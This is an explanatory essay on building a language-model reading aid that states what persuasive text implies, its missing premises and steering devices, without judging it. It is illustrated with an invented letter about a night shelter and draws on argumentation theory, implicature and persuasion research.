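# Training language models to state what persuasive text implies, without judging it

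## What the model is asked to do, and the case for it

A reading aid shows readers what a text implies and how it steers them. Developers can now build one on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of writing to predict the next word and so can produce text. Given an editorial, a campaign leaflet or an advertisement, the model states the conclusion the text leads readers towards. It also supplies the unstated premises (the facts and assumptions behind the conclusion) and points out how wording, selection and order steer readers towards it. It gives no opinion on whether the conclusion is true, leaving readers to decide.

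Take an invented letter to a local newspaper:

> Since the night shelter opened in March, three shops on Mill Street have closed. The council will not say who approved it. When will it stop putting outsiders before families?

A good reading aid would return something like this:

| Part of the output | What the model reports | Words that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Implied conclusion | The council was wrong to let the shelter open. | The whole letter, above all the closing question |
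| Missing premise | The shelter stands on Mill Street or near it. | The first sentence, which gives a street for the shops and none for the shelter |
| Missing premise | The shelter caused the closures, or helped to. | "Since the night shelter opened" |
| Missing premise | The council has something to hide about the approval. | "will not say who approved it" |
| Missing premise | The people who use the shelter are outsiders. | "outsiders" |
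| Missing premise | The council has been favouring them over families, and ought not to. | "stop putting outsiders before families" |
| Steering by selection | The letter counts closures since March and gives no count for the months before. | "three shops on Mill Street have closed" |
| Steering by wording | "Will not say" presents the council's silence as a refusal. | "will not say" |
| Steering by form | The accusation comes inside a question that asks only for a date. | "When will it stop" |

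The right-hand column lets the reader check the model's output against the letter. *Persuasion Index* (2026), an open-source tool that scores the rhetoric of arguments on 15 dimensions, similarly traces every score to particular words or structures in the text.

The table contains no verdicts, meaning the model's own judgements on whether a claim is true, an argument is good, an author is honest or a text should be believed. The output should be the same whether or not the shelter drove customers away from Mill Street, and whether or not rents went up, because it describes only the letter. The conclusion could be worded in other ways (for instance, that the shelter should close), and choosing among them is harder than the table suggests.

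### What other tools would return

A fact-checker picks out the statements that evidence could settle. The letter has three: the shelter opened in March, three shops have closed since, and the council has not named whoever approved it. If all three are true, the letter passes, even though nobody has checked its main implied claim, that the shelter caused the shops to close.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, describe this gap in automated systems that translate claims into logical formulae and test whether they follow from verified premises. They call content misleading when it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. One of their examples is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her". Readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed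 to the decision, though "and" asserts neither. Similarly, "since" in the Mill Street example asserts an order of events, and the reader adds the cause as an implicature, something conveyed beyond what the words say.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats the gap as a real limit on what those methods can do. The gap matters less for arithmetic claims. VeriFin, for example, a system that checks financial claims against filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims. For rhetorical claims, Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the inferences readers are likely to draw, then checking each inference and lowering the claim's score for those that fail. Listing the inferences is close to a reading aid, but checking and scoring them produces a verdict on the claim.

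Fact-checks also tend to arrive after a claim has spread and address one claim at a time, as Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. A letter about three shops may never be fact-checked.

A fallacy detector would probably label the letter "post hoc", the error of inferring that one event caused another because it came first. That label evaluates the reasoning but doesn't state the causal claim. Detectors also have trouble telling good uses of a reasoning pattern from bad ones. An appeal to expert opinion, for example, is sound when it cites a climatologist on climate and fallacious when it cites a talk-show host. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, had a language model write sound arguments that follow the same patterns as known fallacies. A classifier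 that wrongly flagged 16.6% of the non-fallacious comments in a standard benchmark flagged 58.9% of the new arguments. A careful letter that quoted Mill Street shopkeepers on the trade they had lost since March might well get the same label as the careless one.

A summary of the letter would be something like "Three Mill Street shops have closed since a night shelter opened, and the writer criticises the council's secrecy and priorities." This is accurate, but it repeats the letter's word "since", which suggests that the shelter caused the closures.

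### Where the idea comes from

Teachers of critical thinking have long asked students to do what the reading aid does. The entry *Critical Thinking* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the use of the term for an educational goal to the philosopher John Dewey in 1910. Edward Glaser showed by experiment in 1941 that schools could improve the skill. The entry's list of the components of critical thinking includes noticing an argument and working out its structure and content "as a preliminary to evaluating its strength". The reading aid does this preliminary work and leaves the evaluation to the reader.

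Robert Ennis, whose lists of critical-thinking abilities shaped much of this teaching, distinguishes three kinds of unstated assumption that students should learn to find in *The Nature of Critical Thinking* (2011): presuppositions, which a statement needs in order to make sense; assumptions the reasoning needs to be at its strongest; and assumptions the arguer actually used. The letter's closing question on Mill Street presupposes that the council has been putting outsiders first. The argument is at its strongest if the shops would have survived without the shelter. That the writer believes this is a hypothesis, which the letter alone may not settle.

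Computer scientists came to the same task through argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) divide the work into finding the argumentative passages, sorting them into claims and premises, and deciding which support or attack which. Some systems now also propose unstated premises. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) have a language model find the main conclusion, work backwards to whatever supports or attacks it, and then propose plausible implicit premises for each link. They tried the system on a textbook argument that a teacher will have to pass every student, because failed students leave and the college wants their fees. The system added the premises that the board would act to prevent failures and that the teacher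 must follow the board. Pirozelli and colleagues warn that this step can also produce trivial premises, which someone then has to filter out.

The nearest precedent for asking the model not to judge the text comes from linguists. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked annotators to reconstruct the arguments in tweets about immigration and COVID-19, including enthymemes, which are arguments with a missing premise or conclusion. The annotators had to name the pattern of inference behind a tweet and supply whatever the conclusion needed to follow. Pastor and Oostdijk set aside whether the pattern was a fallacy because they wanted to recover the argument's meaning, not grade it.

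In December 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, described a consumer version. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "rhetoric highlighting", a layer over whatever a person reads or writes that marks insinuation, loaded language, buried assumptions, selective quotation, misused citations and the like. A reader would see a light underline or a coloured highlight and could hover over it for a one-line explanation. The proposal belongs to a wider series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), on tools to help people reason and coordinate as AI advances. Forethought suggests five processing steps:

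1. Split the text into claims, implied ones included.
2. Fetch the relevant passages of any works the text cites, along with other background.
3. Run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, for the different types of rhetorical issue.
4. Estimate the impact and severity of each possible issue.
5. Decide which issues to flag, given their severity, the clarity of the flag and how repetitive the flags have become.

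Someone who reads a 20-sentence page in two minutes reads 600 sentences in an hour. If each sentence needs five calls to a language model and each call uses 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. Forethought roughly estimated that this would cost at least $1 at December 2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. It judged this too expensive for most people to leave running all the time, but easily worthwhile for high-stakes or widely read text. It also thought five calls per sentence was probably excessive. The three sentences about Mill Street would cost half a cent to process at the low end of the range.

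The reading aid shares Forethought's first step and also attaches comments to the text, but it differs at the fourth step. Forethought wants to flag sentences that are "persuasive-but-misleading", which requires its tool to judge which sentences mislead and how badly.

### Training and scoring terms

Developers can get a language model to act as a reading aid in several ways. The easiest is prompting, which means describing the task in words, perhaps with an example or two. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the parameters by training the model further on texts paired with the outputs they want, such as a few thousand letters with good reconstructions. A reconstruction is an explicit statement of a text's argument, including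 the parts the writer left out. When the pairs consist of instructions and good responses across many tasks, developers call the process instruction tuning.

In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two outputs for the same text, and training makes outputs like the chosen one more likely. Often a separate reward model first learns to predict those choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents instruction tuning, reward models and the optimisation that follows as stages of one standard recipe. That optimisation commonly uses reinforcement learning, which *Post-training* (Mueller and Gao, 2026) defines as learning through experience instead of by copying training data. The model writes its own outputs and receives a numerical reward for each, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward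 may come from a reward model or from a program such as a logic checker. Researchers call the second kind a verifiable reward.

Researchers score the model by comparing its list with one written by people. Suppose the model reports six implied claims, the human list has eight, and four appear on both. Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right, here 4/6 or 67%. Recall is the share of the human list that the model found, here 4/8 or 50%. Reporting something the text does not contain (a false alarm) lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 57%. When the model must choose one label per item, researchers also report accuracy, the share of its labels that match the human ones.

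All of these scores count the human list as correct, so it matters how much people agree with one another. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Two people who agree on 80% of items, when guessing would yield 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for any number of annotators. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For a corpus of sentences labelled as arguments for, arguments against or no argument, Pietroń and colleagues give a kappa of 0.723, just over the 0.7 that researchers commonly accept as reliable. Annotators find it harder to agree on what a writer left out, and Pastor and Oostdijk report an alpha of 0.516 for their tweets.

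### The case in four premises

The case for the design runs as follows:

1. Persuasive text moves readers partly through what it leaves unstated.
2. A model can state that content faithfully.
3. It can do so without passing judgement.
4. A reader who sees the content stated assesses it instead of absorbing it.

So the reader remains the judge.

The word "partly" is needed in the first premise because most omissions are innocent. Speakers skip what their listeners already accept, and conversation would be very slow if they didn't. An omission becomes a problem when the missing statement is contestable. Pastor and Oostdijk cite the linguist Anne Reboul's explanation that readers have to reconstruct the missing statement themselves, so they take it for their own idea and believe it more readily.

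A news headline can work the same way as the Mill Street letter. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested headlines from 130 vaccine stories on thousands of people and estimated the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links. The most-viewed link, with 54.9 million views, had a headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline put the two events in order and let readers connect them. The researchers estimated that vaccine-sceptical stories without a fact-checker's flag lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. The unflagged stories had a larger total effect because they were viewed more, although flagged misinformation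 did more harm per view.

Faithfulness, in the second premise, means that the reconstruction conveys everything the text conveys and nothing more. A reconstruction of the Mill Street text would be unfaithful if it attributed to the writer the view that homeless people are criminals, which the text doesn't convey, or if it mentioned only dissatisfaction with the council and omitted the shelter, the shops and the link between them.

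A single adverb can break the third premise, as when a model reports that the letter "wrongly" suggests a cause. Even a neutral list of steering moves may sound like an accusation. When Guo and colleagues taught people and language models to recognise persuasion strategies, they tested a reminder that using a strategy does not by itself make a claim false. Withholding the verdict also has a practical advantage, because a reader who distrusts the developer's politics can still check the letter's words to see whether it implies that the shelter closed the shops. To check a verdict on the shelter, the reader would need evidence from outside the letter.

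The fourth premise is that people are more likely to question an implied claim once it is stated openly, and research on an Italian election hints that this is true. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study by Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues of campaign slogans from 2006, which implied that the Left would bring in property taxes or open the borders. Voters largely did not object to these suggestions, but when pilot versions made the same claims openly, people resisted at once and found them implausible. The designers of a reading aid hope for a similar effect when a third party states the claim, so that someone who reads "the shelter caused the closures" will stop and ask whether it did.

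## Conclusions and premises a text leaves unstated

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle observed that public speakers leave out what their listeners can supply. To show that Doreius has won a contest whose prize was a crown, a speaker only has to say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows that Olympic victors receive a crown. Logicians took the word enthymeme from the *Rhetoric*.

According to Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, Aristotle defined an enthymeme as reasoning from likelihoods or signs, and thought it often, but not always, had fewer premises than a full argument. So he probably didn't use the word to mean an argument with a missing part. The Stoics redefined it as an incomplete syllogism, and European logic followed them. A syllogism is valid, which means its conclusion must be true if its premises are, so completing an enthymeme in the Stoic sense should produce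 a valid argument.

Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Enthymemes, Argumentation Schemes and Topics*, keep the familiar definition but relax that requirement. They point out that most everyday reasoning relies on defeasible generalisations, which hold in normal cases and allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is still acceptable as a generalisation even though penguins don't. A strict completion of the Mill Street letter needs a premise like "whenever shops close after a shelter opens, the shelter is to blame", which a single counterexample refutes. A defeasible completion needs only the premise that the shelter is usually to blame in such cases. The writer would more readily accept this weaker claim, and a reading aid that supplied the strict one would make the letter look sillier than it is.

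Arguments very often leave premises unstated. Hitchcock sampled arguments from scholarly books and calls to radio phone-ins. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones.

### When the conclusion is missing too

LibreTexts' *Locating Unstated Conclusions*, from a logic textbook by Bradley Dowden, treats unstated conclusions as rarer than unstated premises and harder to find. An analyst looking for a missing premise can work from the conclusion and the stated premises, but when the conclusion is missing, only the premises are left. One of the text's examples comes from Gil Scott-Heron's poem "Whitey on the Moon", which sets a rat bite and a rising rent beside the moon landing. The lines don't mention public spending, but anyone who put those facts together would expect the audience to conclude that the government spends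 too much on moon shots and too little on poor people who aren't white. Dowden distinguishes such a passage from a jumble of remarks by asking whether it is clear what conclusion the writer hopes readers will draw. He has no mechanical test for this and accepts that some cases are borderline.

The Mill Street letter leaves both its conclusion and its premises unstated, and the choice of either affects the other. The conclusion could be that the council was wrong to let the shelter open or that the shelter should close, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. The first requires a premise about what the council knew or should have foreseen. The second requires the premise that closing the shelter now would do some good, which is far from obvious once the shops have gone.

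### Too many ways to fill the gap

Suppose the conclusion is that the shelter should close. Call this C, and let P stand for the stated facts taken together: the shelter opened in March, three shops on Mill Street have closed since, and the council will not say who approved it. P does not guarantee C, since all of P could be true on a street where a landlord had doubled the rent. Any of these additions would make the argument valid:

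- If P, then C.
- Any shelter should close if three shops on Mill Street have closed since it opened and the council will not say who approved it.
- If three shops on Mill Street have closed since the shelter opened, then the shelter drove them out, and a shelter that drives out shops should close.
- All night shelters should close.

The last of these makes the stated facts unnecessary, because the conclusion would follow even if every shop on Mill Street were thriving. It breaks a requirement that Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, calls "preservation", which says that the stated premises should still be needed after another is added. He also shows that infinitely many candidates meet this requirement. Take any of the infinitely many statements Q from which the conclusion C follows, and add "either P is false or Q is true", where P is the stated premise. Since P rules out the first half,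 Q must be true, and C follows.

Any added premise X that makes the argument from P to C valid entails "if P, then C", because X and P together entail C exactly when X alone entails that conditional. A statement is at least as probable as any statement that entails it, so this trivial premise is at least as probable as any of the alternatives. But it is useless to a reader, who learns only that the writer thinks the conclusion follows.

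### Rules for choosing a premise

Ennis's distinction between needed and used assumptions leads to two different instructions. To find a needed assumption, the analyst picks the most plausible premise that would complete the argument. This applies a form of the principle of charity, the practice of giving an argument its best chance. Burke objects that, on reflection, the most plausible candidate will always be the trivial one, so charity alone can never justify choosing a more informative one. To find a used assumption, the analyst asks what the writer had in mind and treats the answer as a hypothesis that has to explain the wording and the circumstances. In the Mill Street example, the closing question is good evidence that the writer thinks families should come first, though learning that the writer owned one of the three shops might change that interpretation.

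Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, proposes a procedure that avoids the trivial premise:

1. Write the argument as a conditional, "if P, then C".
2. Find the terms that occur more than once.
3. Replace them with variables, so that the conditional covers every case of the same kind.
4. Put the result into ordinary English.

In the Mill Street argument, "the shelter" occurs in both the facts and the conclusion, so the procedure gives the premise "anything should close if it opened in March, three shops on Mill Street have closed since, and the council will not say who approved it". By that premise, a library should also close if it opened the same month and the council will not say who approved it. Hitchcock wants his premise to be open to this sort of reply. He considers the argument that the contraceptive Depo-Provera is safe because it is effective. If the drug happens to be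 safe, the trivial premise "if it is effective, it is safe" counts as true on the standard logical reading of "if", and nobody can use it to show what is wrong with the argument. The general premise that effective contraceptives are safe can be refuted with a single counterexample, and Hitchcock gives the Dalkon Shield, which was effective but dangerous.

How far to generalise is a matter of judgement. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. If the hidden principle covers all activities, a critic can reply that it would also justify legalising driving without a seat belt, which is no more dangerous than hang-gliding. That seems unfair to someone who was talking about drugs. Hitchcock proposes generalising as widely as context and plausibility allow, which again requires charity. In the Mill Street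 example, a charitable reading might restrict the principle to shelters, so it would no longer cover the library.

Argumentation schemes are another source of premises. A scheme is a template for a common kind of defeasible argument, together with critical questions that test it. For example, in the scheme for expert opinion, an expert in a field asserts something within that field, so the claim is plausibly true. The critical questions concern the expert's credibility, reliability and evidence, and whether other experts agree. Walton, Reed and Macagno (2008), in *Schemes and Enthymemes*, use schemes as evidence for what an argument leaves out, since an analyst who recognises the template can see which parts of it the text hasn't filled. The Mill Street letter fits a scheme for arguing from correlation to cause, followed by one for arguing from bad consequences to a recommendation. Walton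 and colleagues also warn about the straw man fallacy, in which an analyst attributes to a writer a more extreme position than the writer holds. A scheme gives some protection against this because its generalisations allow exceptions, but only if the analyst has picked the right scheme.

Researchers who build datasets tend to prefer adding as few statements as possible. In *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts*, Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2019) gave annotators 719 pairs of statements from 112 short argumentative texts and asked them to make each connection explicit with as few simple sentences as they could. The annotators linked "capital punishment is not a solution" to the remark that courts may make mistakes by adding "Mistakes don't lead to solutions" and a sentence saying that courts decide on capital punishment. In an earlier project without this instruction, people's answers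 varied widely in wording and number. Generic statements, which concern whole classes of things, made up 84% of the clauses that Becker's annotators added, compared with 64% of those in the original texts. That fits Hitchcock's view that arguments rely on generalisations, although agreement on these labels was only fair (a kappa of 0.34).

For the Mill Street letter, the rules would produce something like this:

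| Rule | What it adds to the letter |
|---|---|
| The most plausible premise that makes the argument valid (Ennis's needed assumption, on Burke's analysis) | If the stated facts hold, the shelter should close. |
| The best explanation of the writer's words (Ennis's used assumption) | Outsiders should not come before families. |
| The widest plausible generalisation (Hitchcock) | Any shelter should close if three shops on Mill Street have closed since it opened and the council will not say who approved it. |
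| A matching scheme (Walton and colleagues) | When shops close after a shelter opens, the shelter is usually a cause, and whatever drives out shops should generally go. |
| The shortest link (Becker and colleagues) | The shelter drove the shops out. |

Most readers of the letter would probably recognise the shortest link, but it gives no reason to close anything, so it doesn't make the argument valid. The trivial premise does, but no reader would recognise it.

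Much of the disagreement comes from a difference of purpose. Burke separates finding the argument the writer intended from finding the strongest argument the stated facts could support. For the second task, he recommends that the analyst name an unstated premise only if they accept it, and otherwise criticise the step from facts to conclusion directly. That may be good advice for a critic, but a reading aid can't follow it, because a model that listed only the premises it accepted would reveal what it believed about the shelter. In his textbook *Reasoning*, which Burke also discusses, Michael Scriven instead advises the analyst to look for the weak and debatable assumptions on which an argument depends. In the Mill Street example, one such assumption is "no other change since March explains the closures". A model that chose it because it is weak would also be judging the argument. Both methods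 bring the model's opinions into the reconstruction, even if no sentence of the output expresses one.

In his later chapter, Hitchcock concludes that usually no premise is missing. People who reason to themselves that today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday, have no sense of leaving anything out, and they can't be omitting a premise because their audience already knows it, since they have no audience but themselves. Hitchcock thinks they follow a general rule that takes them from premise to conclusion. If so, a reading aid should be careful with "the writer assumes that shelters drive out shops", because the writer may never have had that thought. It can safely report that the step from the shelter to the closures relies on that claim.

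Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst suggested a different target, the propositions that a listener can hold the speaker to. Burke rejects it because he wants either the intended argument or the strongest one. But it suits a reading aid better, because a newspaper reader has only the text, not the writer's private thoughts or the best possible case against the shelter. Linguists also have tests for what a text conveys.

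### What "since" conveys

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of implicature in *Logic and Conversation*, a 1967 lecture published in 1975. He proposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate by giving enough information but not too much, saying what they believe and have evidence for, being relevant and being clear. When a remark seems not to meet these expectations, listeners look for something the speaker could mean that would meet them. In one of Grice's examples, which the linguist Bottyan discusses, one person remarks that Smith doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days, and another replies that Smith has been visiting New York a lot. The reply is relevant only if Smith has, or may have, a girlfriend there.

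A reader of the Mill Street letter can reason in the same way:

1. The writer is presumably trying to be relevant.
2. The date on which the shelter opened has no bearing on the shops unless the shelter had something to do with their closing.
3. The writer can expect readers to see this, and does nothing to stop them.
4. So the writer means that the shelter had something to do with it.

Readers don't consciously go through these steps, but Grice held that it must be possible to reconstruct them. He also held that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* illustrates this with the sentence "Some athletes smoke", which suggests that not all of them do, though a speaker can consistently add "in fact, all of them do". The Mill Street writer could likewise have written, "Since the night shelter opened in March, three shops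 on Mill Street have closed, though the shelter had nothing to do with it." That sentence is odd but consistent, whereas "The shelter drove out three shops, though it had nothing to do with their closing" contradicts itself.

The word "since" complicates the test, because it can also mean "because". Perhaps the added clause only tells readers which meaning the writer intended and cancels nothing. Another of Grice's tests is to say the same thing in different words and see whether the suggestion remains. "The night shelter opened in March. Three shops on Mill Street closed in the months after" contains no causal word but still suggests that the shelter caused the closures. The suggestion therefore comes largely from putting the two facts side by side. The encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature* notes that Grice gave a similar explanation of why "and" often suggests an order in time.

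His theory is less good at determining exactly what a speaker implies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among its problems. The four steps above lead only to "something to do with it". Perhaps customers felt unsafe, or the shelter took up parking spaces, or the council paid for it by raising business rates. Any of these would make the first sentence relevant. A reading aid that reported "the shelter's users frightened customers away" would be attributing one of several possible explanations to the writer.

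"The council will not say who approved it" also implies more than it states. Readers will assume that a three-sentence letter mentions the council's silence because it matters, and they will guess that someone acted improperly. The writer could cancel the suggestion by adding "because it never names individual planning officers".

### What "stop" takes for granted

The closing question differs because its accusation of favouritism is a presupposition. The standard test for a presupposition is to change the sentence in a way that would normally remove its commitments, such as negating it or turning it into a question, and see which ones remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", from which it follows that the knave did something illegal and that somebody stole the tarts. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave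 that stole the tarts?" no longer commit the speaker to the knave's guilt, but both still presuppose that somebody stole the tarts.

Apply this to the council:

- The council will stop putting outsiders before families.
- The council will not stop putting outsiders before families.
- Will the council stop putting outsiders before families?
- If the council stops putting outsiders before families, the shops may return.

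Every version presupposes the favouritism. The negation test has an exception, though. A speaker can say "The council hasn't stopped putting outsiders first, because it never did" to reject someone else's description of the matter. Without the "because" clause, listeners would assume the favouritism is continuing.

Presuppositions are awkward to challenge. In the linguist Potts's example, "Sam quit smoking", someone who answers "No, he didn't" still accepts that Sam used to smoke. A reader who answers the Mill Street question with "next year" or "never" also accepts the accusation. To dispute a presupposition in conversation, the listener has to interrupt with something like "Hey, wait a minute: I didn't know that Sam smoked!" A newspaper reader cannot interrupt and can only write another letter. *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises. Presumptions in Enthymemes* (2013) describes this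 as a shift in the burden of proof, because a speaker who takes something for granted leaves the hearer to show that it is unacceptable.

The question also acts as a statement, since nobody expects the council to reply with a date. Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, treat such questions, along with imperatives and reported speech, as implicit assertions, and study ways to extract them from the 2016 US presidential debates and online commentary. Here the assertion would be that the council ought to stop.

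The tests sort the letter's unstated content as follows:

| Words | What they convey | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Since the night shelter opened" | The shelter had something to do with the closures. | Add "though the shelter had nothing to do with it". | No contradiction, so an implicature |
| "will not say" | The council has something to hide. | Add "because it never names planning officers". | No contradiction, so an implicature |
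| "who approved it" | Somebody approved the shelter. | Ask "Will the council say who approved it?" | Still taken for granted, so a presupposition |
| "outsiders" | The shelter's users are the outsiders. | Add "I mean the developers from the city". | No contradiction, so an implicature |
| "stop putting outsiders before families" | The council has been putting outsiders before families. | Negate the sentence. | Still taken for granted, so a presupposition |

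The row for "outsiders" is easy to overlook. No sentence in the letter identifies the shelter's users as outsiders. Readers infer that they are because the closing question would otherwise be unrelated to the first two sentences.

The table omits some premises that the argument for closing the shelter depends on. One is roughly that a street's shops matter more than beds for people with nowhere to sleep, though it is doubtful that the letter conveys this. The letter also suggests that the council has something to hide, which the argument does not require. Helgesson's (2002) *What Is Implicit?* classifies implicit assumptions by whether they follow from the text or are reasonable interpretations of it, and by what the author intended. A reading aid needs a similar distinction so that readers can tell what the letter conveys from what the argument requires.

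### Insinuation and deniability

Suppose a councillor complains that the letter blames the shelter for ruining Mill Street. The writer can answer, "I gave the dates when things happened. You connected them." Dowden's textbook describes speakers who are good at innuendo doing the same. This works because an implicature is cancellable, so the writer can later claim never to have implied anything.

In *Insinuation, Common Ground, and the Conversational Record* (2018), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp studies remarks whose main point the speaker deliberately keeps off the record. Camp argues that the speaker can often deny this point even when both people know what was meant and each knows that the other knows. The speaker usually does so by pretending that a more innocent reading was the natural one. On Camp's account, what two people mutually understand can therefore differ from what each can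 be held to on the conversational record.

Some implications of the Mill Street letter are easier to disown than others. The writer can easily disown the causal claim, and almost as easily the hint of impropriety. The accusation of favouritism is harder to disown, because anyone who asks when the council will stop doing something has assumed that the council does it. The writer can still deny that "outsiders" meant the people who sleep at the shelter, but few readers would believe the denial.

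A reading aid states the insinuation openly, which removes much of this cover. Someone who writes "three shops have closed since March" can't easily be shown to be wrong, but a model that reports "the letter implies that the shelter closed the shops" is making a claim about what the writer meant. That claim may be wrong, because some people who write such letters mean only to record the dates. The reading aid shows the letter's words beside each item, and those words are the main protection that both the reader and the writer have against the model's mistakes.

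Philosophers disagree about whether a person who misleads in this way does less wrong than one who lies. A traditional view holds that misleading is better. The usual example is St Athanasius, whose pursuers didn't recognise him and asked where Athanasius was. He answered truthfully that Athanasius was not far away. One defence, which Jonathan Adler (1997) explores in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating*, is that listeners bear some responsibility for the inferences they draw, whereas someone who is lied to can only trust the speaker. Jennifer Saul (2012), in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, argues that the method of deception usually makes no moral difference in itself. In one of her cases, a man who wants to kill a guest with a peanut allergy cooks the meal in peanut oil. Asked whether there are peanuts in the food, he answers truthfully that he didn't put any in. Few people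 would think better of him for avoiding a lie. Saul accepts, however, that the choice between lying and misleading can reveal something about a person's character.

If Saul is right, a letter that contains only true statements can wrong its readers as much as a false one, and a fact-check that finds no errors in it leaves out something important. Adler's point about responsibility provides a different reason to want a reading aid, since readers can hardly take responsibility for an inference they never noticed making. The reading aid can't take a side by calling the letter misleading, because that would judge the writer and the shelter.

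### Whether readers absorb what a text implies

This matters because, as experiments from the 1970s suggest, readers often lose track of what a text stated. William Brewer (1977), in *Memory for the Pragmatic Implications of Sentences*, found that people who had read that a hungry python caught a mouse tended to recall that the python ate it. Richard Harris and Gregory Monaco (1978) reviewed this research in *Psychology of Pragmatic Implication*, and Harris's own studies extended it to advertising and the courtroom.

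For *Comprehension of Pragmatic Implications in Advertising* (1977), Harris played people invented commercials, some of which asserted a claim while others only implied it. In one, a voice urged listeners to get through a whole winter without colds and then told them to take "Eradicold" pills as directed, but never said that the pills prevent colds. Listeners then marked statements about the products as true, false or impossible to tell, and they often marked the implied claims as true, much as they did the asserted ones. Warning them about the difference only partly helped. Harris and colleagues had found the same confusion in a 1975 study of mock courtroom testimony. Listeners who heard a witness say "I ran up to the burglar alarm" tended to remember that he rang it, even after being told not to treat implications as facts.

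These results support the claim that readers add unstated content and forget where it came from, but they are weaker evidence of persuasion. A listener who marks "Eradicold prevents colds" as true may mean only that the commercial gave that impression, and the participants had no reason to care about a fictional pill. The testimony study is more worrying because jurors must decide a case on what they remember a witness saying. If they remember an implication as a statement, the witness can still deny having said it.

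A study of vaccine headlines on Facebook by Allen, Watts and Rand (*Science*, 2024) provides evidence of an effect on people's intentions. In its two experiments, a total of 18,725 people reported how likely they were to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine could harm people's health. Once the researchers took that into account, whether the headline was true made little difference. To estimate the effect of links on Facebook in early 2021, they combined crowd workers' ratings, a statistical model and data on how many people had seen each link. Flagged links received 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points,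 a 46-fold difference in total effect.

The larger figure assumes, among other things, that a headline affects people in a survey as it would in a Facebook feed, and that the effects of repeated exposures add up. It also measures people's intentions to get vaccinated, not how many did. A more basic difficulty for the reading aid is that the study compares flagged content with unflagged content, not stated claims with implied ones. The headline about the doctor's death might frighten readers because they infer that the vaccine killed him, or just because it makes them think about death and vaccines together. The finding that suggested harm mattered more than truth favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

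In *An Experimental Comparison of Conclusion-Drawing by the Communicator and by the Audience*, Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell (1952) played students a recorded speech about devaluing the currency. One version ended by stating the conclusion, and the other left listeners to draw it. More than twice as many students moved towards the speaker's position when the speaker stated the conclusion. Daniel O'Keefe (1997) pooled later experiments in *Standpoint Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* and also found that messages with an explicit conclusion persuade better on average. One likely reason is that some listeners never draw the conclusion themselves.

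But leaving out the conclusion is sometimes more persuasive. Alan Sawyer and Daniel Howard (1991), in *Effects of Omitting Conclusions in Advertisements to Involved and Uninvolved Audiences*, found that advertisements without a stated conclusion worked better on people who had a reason to care about the product, but not on people who had no such reason. The Italian slogans are further evidence, since voters resisted claims when they were stated openly but let them pass when they were implied.

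The first premise of the case for the reading aid is only that persuasive text moves readers *partly* through what it leaves unstated, which is compatible with this evidence that plain statement often works better. The experiments would not support the stronger idea that hidden claims are especially powerful. They also point to a risk in the design. A shopkeeper on Mill Street will see at once what the letter implies, but a visitor who skims it may notice only that some shops have closed. If the reading aid then states that the letter implies the shelter is to blame, it gives the visitor a conclusion that the writer failed to convey.

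## Rhetorical steering by wording, selection and order

Rhetorical steering moves readers towards a conclusion by wording, selection, order or omission instead of by giving a reason. For example, the Mill Street letter calls the people in the shelter outsiders. A reader who has spotted every implied claim in the letter may still think worse of them because of that word, though it gives no reason to.

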